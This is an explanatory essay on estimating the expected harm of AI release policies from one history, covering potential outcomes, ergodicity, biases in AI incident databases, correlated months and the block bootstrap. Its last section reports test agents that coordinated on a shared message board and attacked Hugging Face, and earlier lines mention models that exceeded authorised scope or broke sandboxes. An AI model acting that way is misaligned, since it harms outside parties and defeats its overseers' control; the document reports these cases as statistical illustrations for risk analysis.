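# Estimating the expected harm of AI release policies from a single history of outcomes

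## Expected harm and the single observed history

A release policy is a rule that the developer of an AI model uses to decide who may use it, when, and under what limits. The expected harm of a policy is the average damage across all the ways events could unfold, weighted by their probability. Developers and regulators observe only one history, the sequence of release decisions, circumstances and outcomes that actually happened, so they have to estimate the average from it. The methods for doing this come largely from econometrics and medical statistics, where people have long had to judge an interest-rate rule from one economy or a drug from one patient.

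Suppose a developer decides each month whether to open its newest model to everyone without limits or to restrict it, for instance by blocking dangerous uses or admitting only vetted customers. It wants to know how much harm each option would cause in the coming month. It can see what it did in earlier months, what the circumstances were, and how much harm followed.

Real release decisions involve more than two options, though two are enough to set out the logic. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version for all users, with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos as the version for organisations that apply for access. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking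 behavior* (2026), Fable's safeguards block work such as penetration testing and most biology research, and send those requests to an older model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that four days before Anthropic's release, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, with wider access to follow over some weeks. At the end of the month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) places such options on a spectrum that runs from staged access, through hosted services and downloadable weights, to fully open systems.

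Restricting access to a model also reduces its benefits. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that easier access brings in both more users and more malicious actors. Harm here means the measured damage in a period, and welfare means benefit minus harm.

### Policies, potential outcomes and two kinds of expectation

Number the months $t = 1, 2, \dots$ and let $D_t$ be the decision in month $t$, with $D_t = 1$ for unrestricted and $D_t = 0$ for restricted release. Let $Y_t$ be the harm in that month and $Z_t$ the circumstances, such as the strength of rival models or the number of active attackers. The history $H_{T-1}$ collects all three for every month before month $T$. A release policy is then a function $g$ that takes the history and returns a decision:

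$$D_T = g(H_{T-1}).$$

A potential outcome, $Y_t(d_1, \dots, d_t)$, is the harm that month $t$ would have had under the decisions $d_1, \dots, d_t$, whether or not anyone took them. Bojinov and Shephard (2017) developed this notation for experiments on a single unit over time in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*. It includes every decision up to month $t$ because an earlier release can affect harm in later months, as when an attacker who copied a model's weights in March still has them in June. This effect is called carry-over.

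Future decisions do not appear in the brackets because the framework assumes that what happens today may depend on past and present decisions but not on later ones. *When do common time series estimands have nonparametric causal meaning?* (2019) lists this condition, which it calls non-anticipating outcomes, among the framework's foundations. If an AI developer announces in May that it will open a model in July, attackers and customers may change their plans in June. For the condition to hold, the announcement then has to count as a separate decision.

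Write $Y_T(g)$ for the harm in month $T$ when the earlier decisions are the ones the developer really took and $g$ picks the decision for month $T$. Two different averages of this quantity matter:

$$\text{expected harm} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_T(g)\,\right], \qquad \text{conditional expected harm} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_T(g) \mid H_{T-1}\,\right].$$

Conditional expected harm takes the history as given and averages only over what could happen next. Expected harm also averages over the possible histories. The distinction comes from *Policy Choice in Time Series by Empirical Welfare Maximization* (Kitagawa, Wang and Xu, 2026), which states it for welfare rather than harm. The paper's basic version covers only the next period. If the developer plans to follow $g$ for a year, its early decisions under $g$ also affect later harm through carry-over, so the average has to cover the whole year.

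Both quantities depend on $g$, so a probability of harm is incomplete without specifying the policy, though people often discuss AI risk without doing so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster" and argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Amodei runs Anthropic and so has an interest in the claim that a careful developer makes a difference, but the formal point does not rest on his authority.

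An invented example shows how much the two expectations can differ. Four months in five are quiet and one in five is tense, and the developer knows from the history which kind of month is coming.

| Kind of month | Chance | Harm, unrestricted | Harm, restricted | Extra benefit of unrestricted release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Tense | 0.2 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

The expected harm of unrestricted release is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.0, and that of restricted release is 1.6. Unrestricted release adds 2.4 in expected harm and 3 in benefit, so a developer that had to choose one option permanently would choose it. In a month that the developer knows to be tense, unrestricted release adds 8 in harm and the same 3 in benefit, for a net loss of 5. That loss is the developer's regret for the month, the welfare lost by following the chosen policy instead of the best available one.

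The conflict disappears if the developer may use a rule that responds to the kind of month. As Kitagawa and colleagues note, the best decision given the history is the one that the best overall rule prescribes for that history. The two targets remain different numbers under any rule, and they lead to different decisions when a law, a contract or the need for simplicity limits the developer to cruder rules.

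A developer deciding on next month's release, in conditions that may be changing, needs conditional expected harm. The unconditional figure is no use to it because that figure averages over pasts that did not happen. Kitagawa and colleagues say the unconditional figure is useful for asking what the right decision would have been had events gone differently, for advising a similar developer with a different history, and for choosing one fixed rule for many periods, provided that the process does not change. Every month in the record can contribute to an estimate of the unconditional figure, but an estimate for tense months may have to rely on tense months alone, and two years of data would contain about five of them.

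### What the record leaves out

Only one course of events occurred. The same decisions would have led to a different amount of harm if an attacker had found a flaw a week earlier or a defender had patched it in time. The developer also saw only the outcome of the decision it took each month, so a month of restricted release gives no direct evidence of what would have happened under an open release.

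The number of unseen outcomes grows fast. When each monthly decision is between two options, Bojinov and Shephard count $2^t$ potential outcomes for month $t$, one for each possible sequence of decisions up to and including that month. Three months give eight possible sequences and 14 potential outcomes (2 + 4 + 8), of which the record contains three. Two years give more than 33 million potential outcomes, of which the record contains 24.

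In late September 2026, for example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not stay within its authorised scope as well as the company wanted. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes how OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, nearly two months later. The harm that releasing GPT-6.1 would have caused is a potential outcome that nobody will observe. Outcomes under GPT-6.2 are a poor substitute for it, because the model is different and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in the interval.

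Even if the outcomes of decisions not taken were known, expected harm would remain uncertain because of chance. A developer that could look up the harm under either option for each past month would know which option had done better, but that result could still have been due to luck. Bojinov and Shephard deliberately define their effects within the actual course of events and treat only the assignment of treatments as random, so they need no assumptions about other possible courses. Conversely, observing a thousand parallel worlds in which every developer always restricted its models would establish the expected harm of restriction but not that of open release.

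A simulation has neither problem, because its builder can run both options repeatedly. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between attackers and defenders over software flaws. A public release gives both sides the newest model, and a pre-release gives it to the defenders alone. For each step from one model to the next, the simulation randomly samples the uncertain quantities 150 times, and pre-release is the better choice in 80 to 95 per cent of the samples. The simulation provides outcomes for both options, which no history can, but those outcomes depend on the game's rules and calibration, so an error in either directly affects the result.

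### Stationarity, independence and ergodicity

An analyst can use what did happen to learn about what could have happened only by assuming that different months are in some sense repeated trials of the same thing. Three properties make this assumption precise.

A process is stationary when the probabilities that produce its outcomes stay the same over time. Harm in January and October may then differ, but only by chance. *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (2024), which covers experiments on a single patient, shows that one can partly check for stationarity by looking for drift in outcomes across periods with the same treatment. A developer could similarly compare harm in its earlier and later months of restricted release. Drift is evidence against stationarity, but a short record without drift only weakly supports it.

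Outcomes are independent when knowing one doesn't help predict another. Harms from AI models often won't be independent, since a method that gets around a safeguard can cause damage for several months in a row.

Ergodicity means that the average along one long history converges to the average over all possible histories, so a time average can estimate expected harm. Stationarity alone does not guarantee ergodicity. Stationary outcomes that are independent and have a finite mean are ergodic, and so are many stationary processes with dependent outcomes, as long as the dependence weakens as the time between outcomes grows.

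Before the first month, chance settles a hidden condition: say, whether attackers possess a method that defeats the model's safeguards. With probability one half they have none, and under open release harm is 0 in every month. Otherwise they have one, and harm is 10 in every month. The expected harm of open release is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 = 5.$$

Expected harm is 5 per month, but every history averages either 0 or 10, whether it lasts one month or a thousand, so the time average is always off by 5. If each month's harm were instead drawn independently, with 0 and 10 equally likely, the typical error (the standard deviation of the average) would be 5 after one month and 0.5 after a hundred.

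The process is stationary because, seen from the start, every month has the same even chance of 0 or 10. A check for drift would also find nothing wrong, because the harm never changes within any one history. Such a steady record looks like excellent data, but it provides only a single observation of the hidden condition.

A developer that has completed one month of open release and must decide about the next needs to estimate $\mathbb{E}[Y_2 \mid Y_1]$, which equals $Y_1$. Under the same policy, the second month will bring the same harm as the first, whether that was 10 or 0. One observation therefore determines conditional expected harm exactly, even though no number of observations along one history would determine expected harm, because the process is not ergodic.

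This certainty depends on knowing how the process works. The developer could not tell from a run of tens alone that the condition was permanent, or that it had had an even chance of turning out the other way.

The figure of 5 is still right for a developer that has not yet begun, and for a second developer whose hidden condition is drawn independently. That second developer would be off by 5 if it used the average from the first developer's record. But if the hidden condition is a fact about the world that both share, such as an attack that works on every current model, the second developer can rely on the first one's record.

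When harm is noisy, the developer takes longer to learn which condition holds. Suppose monthly harm is 10 with probability 0.8 in the bad condition and 0.2 in the good one, and is otherwise 0. Given the condition, months are independent. Expected harm is again 5, and the average over a long history is close to 8 in the bad condition or 2 in the good one. After one month with harm of 10, the probability of the bad condition rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and conditional expected harm for the next month is 6.8. After a second such month, it is about 7.6. With more months of data, the developer's estimate approaches the average for the actual condition, not the overall expected harm of 5.

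All of this assumes that the developer released the model openly. Suppose it could instead restrict access, with the same benefit and a certain harm of 3. A developer that considers only the coming month will restrict, because 3 is less than the expected harm of 5 from open release. It will then observe a harm of 3 every month and never learn whether open release would have caused 0 or 10.

### From the record to the next release

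Estimating a policy's future harm from a record of outcomes requires three inferences: from observed harm to past expected harm, from the policy used to the policy considered, and from the past to the future. Suppose a developer has 24 months of data, in which monthly harm averaged 2 over 18 restricted months, 6 over six unrestricted months, and 3 overall.

The average of 3 describes one course of events. Reading it as the expected harm of the policy the developer followed assumes that good and bad luck have roughly cancelled out, and in the case of the hidden condition they never do. Kitagawa and colleagues aim to estimate something slightly different, the average of the conditional expectations in past periods. In their simplest model, where only the current and previous decisions affect the outcome, the expected error of the estimate shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root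 of the number of periods, even without stationarity.

The developer now decides each month whether to open the model. The figure of 6 comes from months when it did, and if those were mostly quiet months, 6 is too low for the others. One correction uses the propensity, the probability of each decision given the circumstances. It also requires overlap, meaning that every decision being compared had a real chance of being made in every kind of circumstance.

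If past decisions were as good as random given the history, one can estimate their average past effect without bias, but even exact knowledge of past effects would not give the effect in the next period without a further assumption linking the two. Kitagawa and colleagues use this point to distinguish their work from that of Bojinov and Shephard. They make an assumption that is weaker than stationarity. Roughly, the best policy for the next period must also have done better in the historical average, by a margin that is not negligible relative to its advantage in the next period. If an outside change adds 5 to harm under both options, the developer's estimates of harm will be too low by 5, but it will still choose the right option. If a new model makes open release far more dangerous and leaves the harm from restricted release unchanged, the old ranking may also be wrong.

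More months of data reduce the chance error in these averages, but only slowly when outcomes depend on one another. They do not correct the bias from tending to open access in quiet months, or ensure that the next model will resemble earlier ones.

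## What the records of AI harm contain

Every estimate of expected harm starts from a figure for the harm in each past month, and nobody observes that figure directly. Analysts build it up from events. If event $i$ did damage $s_i$, and $M_t$ is the set of harmful events in month $t$, the harm in that month is

$$Y_t = \sum_{i \in M_t} s_i.$$

Filling in this formula requires deciding what counts as an event, finding the events, listing each one once, assigning each to the right month, and estimating the damage as a number. For AI, the best-known public sources are two databases that rely mainly on news reports. Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles and other documents, which editors review. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is automated. A news platform supplies clusters of articles, and language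 models sort them.

### How an event becomes an entry

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions of an AI incident. The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment involving an AI system. The OECD calls an event an "incident" only if it led to harm, directly or indirectly, and a "hazard" if it could plausibly do so. Legal definitions are narrower. The EU's AI Act requires actual harm for a "serious incident", while California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to count a failure that recurs. An editor could reasonably record either one incident or a thousand when a single chatbot flaw harms a thousand people.

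An event that fits the definition becomes a database entry only if it passes six filters, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system was at fault, make a record of it, and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fall within its scope. If each filter let through 70 per cent of the events that reached it, only about 12 per cent would become entries. Some harms are also far more likely to pass than others. A fatal robotaxi crash in the United States is very likely to become an entry, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't.

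The two ways of collecting reports tend to produce opposite counting errors. The OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears a week later may create a second entry for the same event. Some of its entries are general stories about a type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, and three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories. Editors at the AI Incident Database try to give each incident its own entry but sometimes combine related events into one.

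| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds and sorts events | Contributors and human editors | A news platform and language models |
| What counts | Alleged harm and near-harm | Incidents (actual harm) and hazards (plausible harm) |
| Total in spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Latest figure | Entry number 1618, end of July 2026 | About 18,935 incidents and hazards, November 2026 |
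| Typical counting error | One entry for several events | Several entries for one event |

The AI Incident Database's entry numbers are only a rough guide to its total. The OECD's combined figure has grown by 30 per cent since the spring, but it includes items such as a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, which the OECD classifies as a hazard.

Growth in the number of entries partly reflects how hard people have looked for incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database for May to July 2026, 37 per cent more than the 108 in the roundup for November to January. Harm did not necessarily rise by the same proportion, because Atherton had gone back through local coverage in Kosovo to find cases that the international press had missed, and at least 15 of the 148 entries concern that country.

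A record's date can also be years later than the incident it describes. The May to July batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021, and one OECD entry dated November 2026 describes exam cheating that it places in 2023. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the counts for past years keep changing, so an analyst who downloads the series twice, a year apart, will get two different histories.

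### Correcting the raw series

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapt to AI the methods that public-health officials use with case reports, which also arrive late, miss many cases and increase when the press takes an interest. They correct for reporting delay, amount of use and media attention, and try the methods on 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents and 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database.

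The correction for delay uses older cases to work out what share of incidents, $F(a)$, usually appears within $a$ months. If a month that ended $a$ months ago has $n_t$ incidents so far, the corrected count in its simplest form is

$$\hat{N}_t = \frac{n_t}{F(a)}.$$

If only 40 per cent of a month's incidents are usually recorded this soon, six recorded incidents in the latest month imply a total of 15. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay before an incident appeared in the records was one day, and 97.7 per cent appeared within four months. Abraham and colleagues therefore corrected only the last four months, multiplying the newest month's count by up to five. For autonomous vehicles, the average delay was 170 days.

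This correction accounts for late reports but not missing ones, since events that never come to light are absent from the delay data too. It also assumes that delays follow the same pattern over time. But before 2019, deepfake reports often arrived years late, and a deliberate search through old coverage, like the one in Kosovo, changes the pattern again. In addition, a multiplier of five counts one chance report as five incidents.

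Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues put exposure and media attention into one regression. With $\mu_t$ as the expected number of incidents, $E_t$ as exposure and $m_t$ as media attention, it is

$$\log \mu_t = \alpha + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 t^2 + \beta_3 m_t + \log E_t.$$

The term $\log E_t$ has no coefficient to estimate, so the model assumes that twice the exposure brings twice the incidents, other things being equal. The other terms describe the rate per unit of exposure.

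Exposure is hard to measure. California makes companies report the miles that their test vehicles drive autonomously, but nobody records how many deepfakes people make. As a proxy, Abraham and colleagues use the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, measured by users' stars, with each star's weight halving every 24 months. From February to September 2025 the database had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, but the figure adjusted for exposure was close to its historical average because the star index had grown so much. They leave open whether risk had returned to normal or the index had just grown faster than the incidents.

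Their measure of media attention is the number of Google searches for "deepfake". The model predicts 1.88 times as many incidents when searches are one standard deviation higher, but the estimate is imprecise (p = 0.121), and its standard error is consistent with anything from a slight fall to a fourfold rise. It is also unclear whether to adjust for searches at all. The adjustment is right if public attention leads journalists to report harms they would otherwise have ignored, but if growing harm makes people search, it removes part of the increase the analyst wants to measure.

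Abraham and colleagues treat the gap between the observed and fitted counts as a signal of excess risk. Because the fitted count includes a time trend, a steady rise in risk that follows the trend would not show up in the gap.

California offers a rare check on the AI Incident Database, because companies that test autonomous vehicles there must report collisions within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database's monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12 with these official reports, or at most 0.20 after allowing for a delay. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its officially reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the number of incidents in the database rose because of the press coverage.

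Some of the mismatch arises because the database also covers other states and includes a case about a navigation app during a wildfire. Even so, a series that can rise when a large fleet stops driving is a poor proxy for monthly harm or basis for forecasts. Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts who know the industry have to interpret the statistics.

### Rates, totals and missing reports

Suppose a database records 40 incidents in one year and 80 in the next, while use of the technology grows from 10 million to 30 million sessions. Incidents have doubled but use has tripled, so the rate has fallen by a third, from 4 to about 2.7 incidents per million sessions.

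Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern for autonomous vehicles in the United States. Companies reported 537 crashes to the federal road-safety regulator for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Miles driven rose from an estimated 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. Companies must report these crashes, but the 2025 mileage is an extrapolation from Waymo's published total and two estimates of that company's share of the industry, 49 and 68 per cent. Using only one of the two estimates would give about 234 million or 137 million miles, and the rate would have fallen with either.

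The expected harm of a release policy depends on the total harm, so a falling rate does not by itself make the policy less harmful. If opening a model to everyone triples its use, the harm from the extra use is part of the effect of that decision, and dividing total harm by the amount of use hides it. The rate is still useful for predicting harm at a different level of use.

Missing reports affect levels and comparisons differently. Let $C_t$ be the recorded incidents, $p_t$ the share of all incidents that get into the record, and $r_t$ the true rate per unit of exposure. Then $C_t = p_t\, r_t\, E_t$, and the change in the true rate between two years is

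$$\frac{r_2}{r_1} = \frac{C_2/E_2}{C_1/E_1} \times \frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

If the record includes 10 per cent of incidents in both years, the true numbers in the example are 400 and 800. The recorded counts and rates are too low by a factor of ten, but the true rate still falls by a third. If the share of incidents recorded drops from 10 per cent in the first year to 5 per cent in the second, the true numbers are 400 and 1,600, and the true rate rises by a third.

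Booth (2026), in *TIME*, cited AI Incident Database figures showing that reports of incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither figure measures how much of the change comes from $p_t$.

A comparison of release policies is reliable only if the record includes the same share of harm under each release decision, as well as over time. That is doubtful, because many more people might notice a problem and talk about it after an open release than after a release to a few vetted customers. If the record included 20 per cent of harm in months of open release and 10 per cent in months of restricted release, the ratio of harm under open release to harm under restriction would look twice as large as it is.

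Even records that capture a constant share of harm can mislead a developer that weighs harm against benefit. In the tense months of the earlier example, unrestricted release added 8 units of harm and 3 of benefit. If the records captured only a quarter of the harm, the added harm would appear to be 2, and unrestricted release would wrongly look worthwhile.

### Counts and damage

Calculating monthly harm also requires knowing the damage from each event, which the databases record poorly or not at all. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to classify entries in the AI Incident Database, including by severity, because there are too many for people to review.

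Abraham and colleagues tried to weight the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents by severity, from 1 for negligible to 50 for severe. Of these, 33 were classed as negligible, 39 as minor, three as substantial and none as severe, although the database includes fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018. One of the three substantial incidents concerned allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The severity labels came from a field meant for effects on national security, so they are a poor measure of physical injury.

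The number of recorded incidents can differ greatly from the amount of harm, as a search for chatbot conversations about self-harm shows. Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When they used a language model to estimate how many cases each entry covered, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries accounted for almost all of the increase, and one of them was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

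Mengesha and colleagues also estimated from usage data that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Depending on the method, harm grew by a factor of 6, at least 5,000, or 1.7. The usage-based estimate is the most credible of the three for the trend, but it applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. OpenAI had measured bad responses in especially challenging conversations, so both yearly totals may be too high. The totals also count bad responses, most of which may not lead to an injury.

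### Attributing harm to a release

Even a complete list of events and damage would not show which release decision caused which harm. The AI Incident Database has fields for a system's developer and its deployer (the organisation that put it to use). Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents and found that those with neither a known developer nor a known deployer mostly involved deepfakes.

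Records that identify the company often don't identify the model. Recent entry titles usually refer to ChatGPT and only occasionally to an underlying model such as GPT-4o. The risk can differ greatly between models. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of bad responses in ChatGPT conversations about self-harm fell from about 60 per cent to 20 per cent in August 2025, and to 8 per cent in October, as OpenAI changed the default model. An incident from that summer could therefore have involved either of two models. OpenAI could look up the model in its logs, but an outside analyst cannot. California's law requires developers to report the most serious incidents to the state but does not require anyone to publish the reports.

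The effect of a release is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, so identifying the model involved in an incident is not enough to measure that effect. Suppose criminals use a newly opened model in ten scams, but in eight of them would have done the same damage with a rival's model. An incident database could correctly link all ten scams to the newly opened model, but keeping that model restricted would have prevented only two. Carry-over also complicates the timing, because harm from an open release may appear in the monthly series only after the developer has restricted access.

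## How much information dependent outcomes carry

When bad months tend to follow bad months, a record of harm contains less information than an equally long record of independent months. If the process is stationary and the dependence fades with time, the average over the record still converges to expected harm, but more slowly.

### Correlated months

Suppose a developer keeps the same release policy for $N$ months. By stationarity, monthly harm has the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ throughout. The average harm over the $N$ months also has expectation $\mu$, even if the months are dependent, because the expectation of a sum always equals the sum of the expectations. Dependence therefore does not bias the average, but it affects how far the average typically falls from $\mu$.

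Let $\rho_k$ be the correlation between the harms of two months that lie $k$ months apart. The variance of the average combines the variance of each month with the covariance of every pair of months. There are $N-k$ pairs that lie $k$ months apart, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[\,1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)\rho_k\right].$$

If the correlations fade fast enough to have a finite sum, the bracket approaches a constant as the record grows, and the variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Dividing $N$ by the bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) does this for simulations of fluid flow.

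Take a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring months that decays geometrically, so that it is 0.64 at two months and 0.51 at three. For this pattern, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives a shortcut that works well in long records:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho} = 36 \times \frac{0.2}{1.8} = 4.$$

Three years of data carry about as much information as four independent months. If monthly harm has a standard deviation of 6, the standard error of the average is 6/√4 = 3. Ignoring the dependence would give 6/√36 = 1. (The full formula gives 4.6 independent months and a standard error of 2.8.) An average of 10 therefore has a rough 95 per cent interval of 4 to 16, instead of 8 to 12. The developer would need about 27 years of data to reduce the standard error to 1.

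With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring months, the average over 36 months would be about as precise as one over 12 independent months. As the correlation approaches 1, the whole series becomes "essentially a single observation", in the words of *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022). Negative correlation, which arises if a bad month usually leads to precautions that make the next one quieter, makes the average more precise than it would be with independent months.

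When dependence never fades, extra months eventually stop helping. In the earlier example of noisy harm under a hidden condition, any two months have a correlation of 0.36 when seen from before the start, however far apart they are. The standard error of the average therefore never falls below 3, and even an endless record carries less information than three independent months. *SiZer for time series* (2007) calls intermediate cases long-range dependent. If the correlation falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the time between months, for instance, the average converges, but a record four times as long carries only twice as much information.

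The same dependence helps a developer that wants to estimate conditional expected harm. In the simplest process with a correlation of 0.8, expected harm for the coming month is $0.2\mu$ plus 0.8 times last month's harm. An error of 3 in the estimate of $\mu$ changes this forecast by only 0.6. Actual harm scatters around the forecast with a standard deviation of 3.6, compared with 6 around $\mu$.

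These figures assume the correlation is known, but a developer has to estimate it from the same short record. *AGB Atmospheres in Binary Environments* (2026), a study of simulated stars, treats its error estimates as unreliable when the series is shorter than 50 times the bracket in the variance formula, which would be 450 months for a bracket of 9. Analysts also tend to underestimate the correlation, and so overstate the effective sample size, because they measure each month's deviation from the record's own average, which shifts with the data. An estimate of 0.7 instead of 0.8 would raise the apparent effective sample size from 4 to 6.4. *Direct comparisons of European primary and secondary frequency standards via satellite techniques* (2019), which faces the same problem with atomic clocks, notes that setting negative correlation estimates to zero gives a more conservative result.

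### Clusters of incidents

Dependence also arises among incidents that share a cause, whenever they happen. Suppose incidents come in clusters of $m$, and any two in the same cluster have correlation $r$ in some feature, such as whether the damage was severe. Each incident then has $m-1$ correlated partners, and the variance of the average grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

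$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r.$$

With clusters of 20 incidents and a within-cluster correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so 210 incidents carry as much information as 20 independent ones. If 30 per cent of the 210 were severe, the standard error of that share would be about 10 percentage points instead of 3.

More incidents from the same clusters add little information. If further searching doubled every cluster to 40, the 420 incidents would carry as much information as 20.5 independent ones. Uneven clusters carry less information than equal ones. If one cluster contained 120 of the 210 incidents and nine others contained ten each, the effective number would fall to about six, because a single cause would dominate the average.

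The correlation $r$ concerns the characteristics of incidents, while the precision of the estimated incident rate depends on the number of clusters. If clusters of 20 incidents start independently, 210 incidents come from ten or eleven clusters, and the estimated rate has a relative standard error of about 31 per cent. Treating every incident as independent would understate that error as 7 per cent.

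### The block bootstrap

An analyst who doesn't want to assume a particular pattern of correlation can estimate the standard error by resampling the record. The ordinary bootstrap draws single months at random, which destroys the dependence between neighbours. The block bootstrap keeps neighbouring months together. *Limit Theory under Network Dependence and Nonstationarity* (2023) describes the version with non-overlapping blocks, which works as follows for an average:

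1. Cut the record into blocks of $\ell$ consecutive months.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and lay them end to end until the new series is as long as the record.
3. Calculate the average of the new series.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The standard deviation of the averages is the estimated standard error.

The blocks may also overlap or have random lengths. *Joint Prediction Regions for time-series models* (2024) explains that random lengths make the new series stationary, which fixed lengths don't quite do. However, random lengths also give larger errors than fixed ones, according to *Limit Theory under Network Dependence and Nonstationarity*.

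The main choice is block length, because short blocks break up runs of bad months and long ones leave too few to resample. According to *Stationary Bootstrap* (2021), the best length grows roughly as the cube root of the number of months, but that rule doesn't specify the multiplier. *Block Length Choice for the Bootstrap of Dependent Panel Data* (2021) starts from the square root, then adjusts the length to the correlations in the data. For 36 months, the cube root is about 3 and the square root is 6.

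Neither length would rescue the developer with 36 months of data and a correlation of 0.8, whose true standard error is 2.8. The variance formula gives the standard error that the block bootstrap would typically report:

| Block length in months | Number of blocks | Typical bootstrap standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3 | 1.8 |

Six-month blocks are much better than single months, but the result is still 40 per cent too low. *Block bootstrap optimality for density estimation with dependent data* (2019) points out that the method reproduces the original dependence only as the record grows. Three years is a short record when bad spells last for months.

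The block bootstrap also cannot create kinds of events that are missing from the history, because every simulated month is a copy of a real one. If the worst month on record had a harm of 20, no simulated month will exceed 20. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance each month, independent of other months, of a disaster with a harm of 1,000. This adds 10 to expected monthly harm, yet about 70 per cent of 36-month records contain no disaster. However many histories the bootstrap simulates from such a record, none will contain one, so the standard error will not reflect the risk of a disaster.

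### Common causes in frontier AI

Several incidents in 2026 illustrate how strongly failures of frontier AI can depend on one another. They occurred during tests, so they are not outcomes of a release policy. But the same kinds of dependence can arise after release, because released models also run as many copies, rely on shared suppliers and increasingly interact.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by the evaluation organisation METR. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a shared message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in total.

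The agents' behavior had several common causes. Many agents were copies of the same models, and many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They could also exchange messages through a shared internal software repository. This was a further source of dependence, because one agent's choice could influence hundreds of others.

Of the 1,200 agents that used the board, 700 took part, or 58 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if their decisions were independent. With a correlation of only 0.01 between agents, the design effect is 13, and the 1,200 agents provide about as much information as 92 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much as two. The correlation, $r$, can't be estimated from this incident alone, because that requires comparing several clusters and the incident is only one. The 58 per cent also applies only to agents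 that used the board. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, for example, 3.5 per cent of all agents would have taken part.

The count depends on the unit chosen. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions and that the campaign touched accounts on four outside services.

How agents cluster matters more to a forecast than how many there are. Suppose 700 agents join an attack in one large test out of 50 and none do in the other 49, an average of 14 per test. If agents acted independently with the same average, nearly every test would have between 6 and 22 participants, and ten tests in a row with none would almost rule out the problem. With clustering, there is an 82 per cent chance that ten tests in a row will have no participants, so a short record is far less informative.

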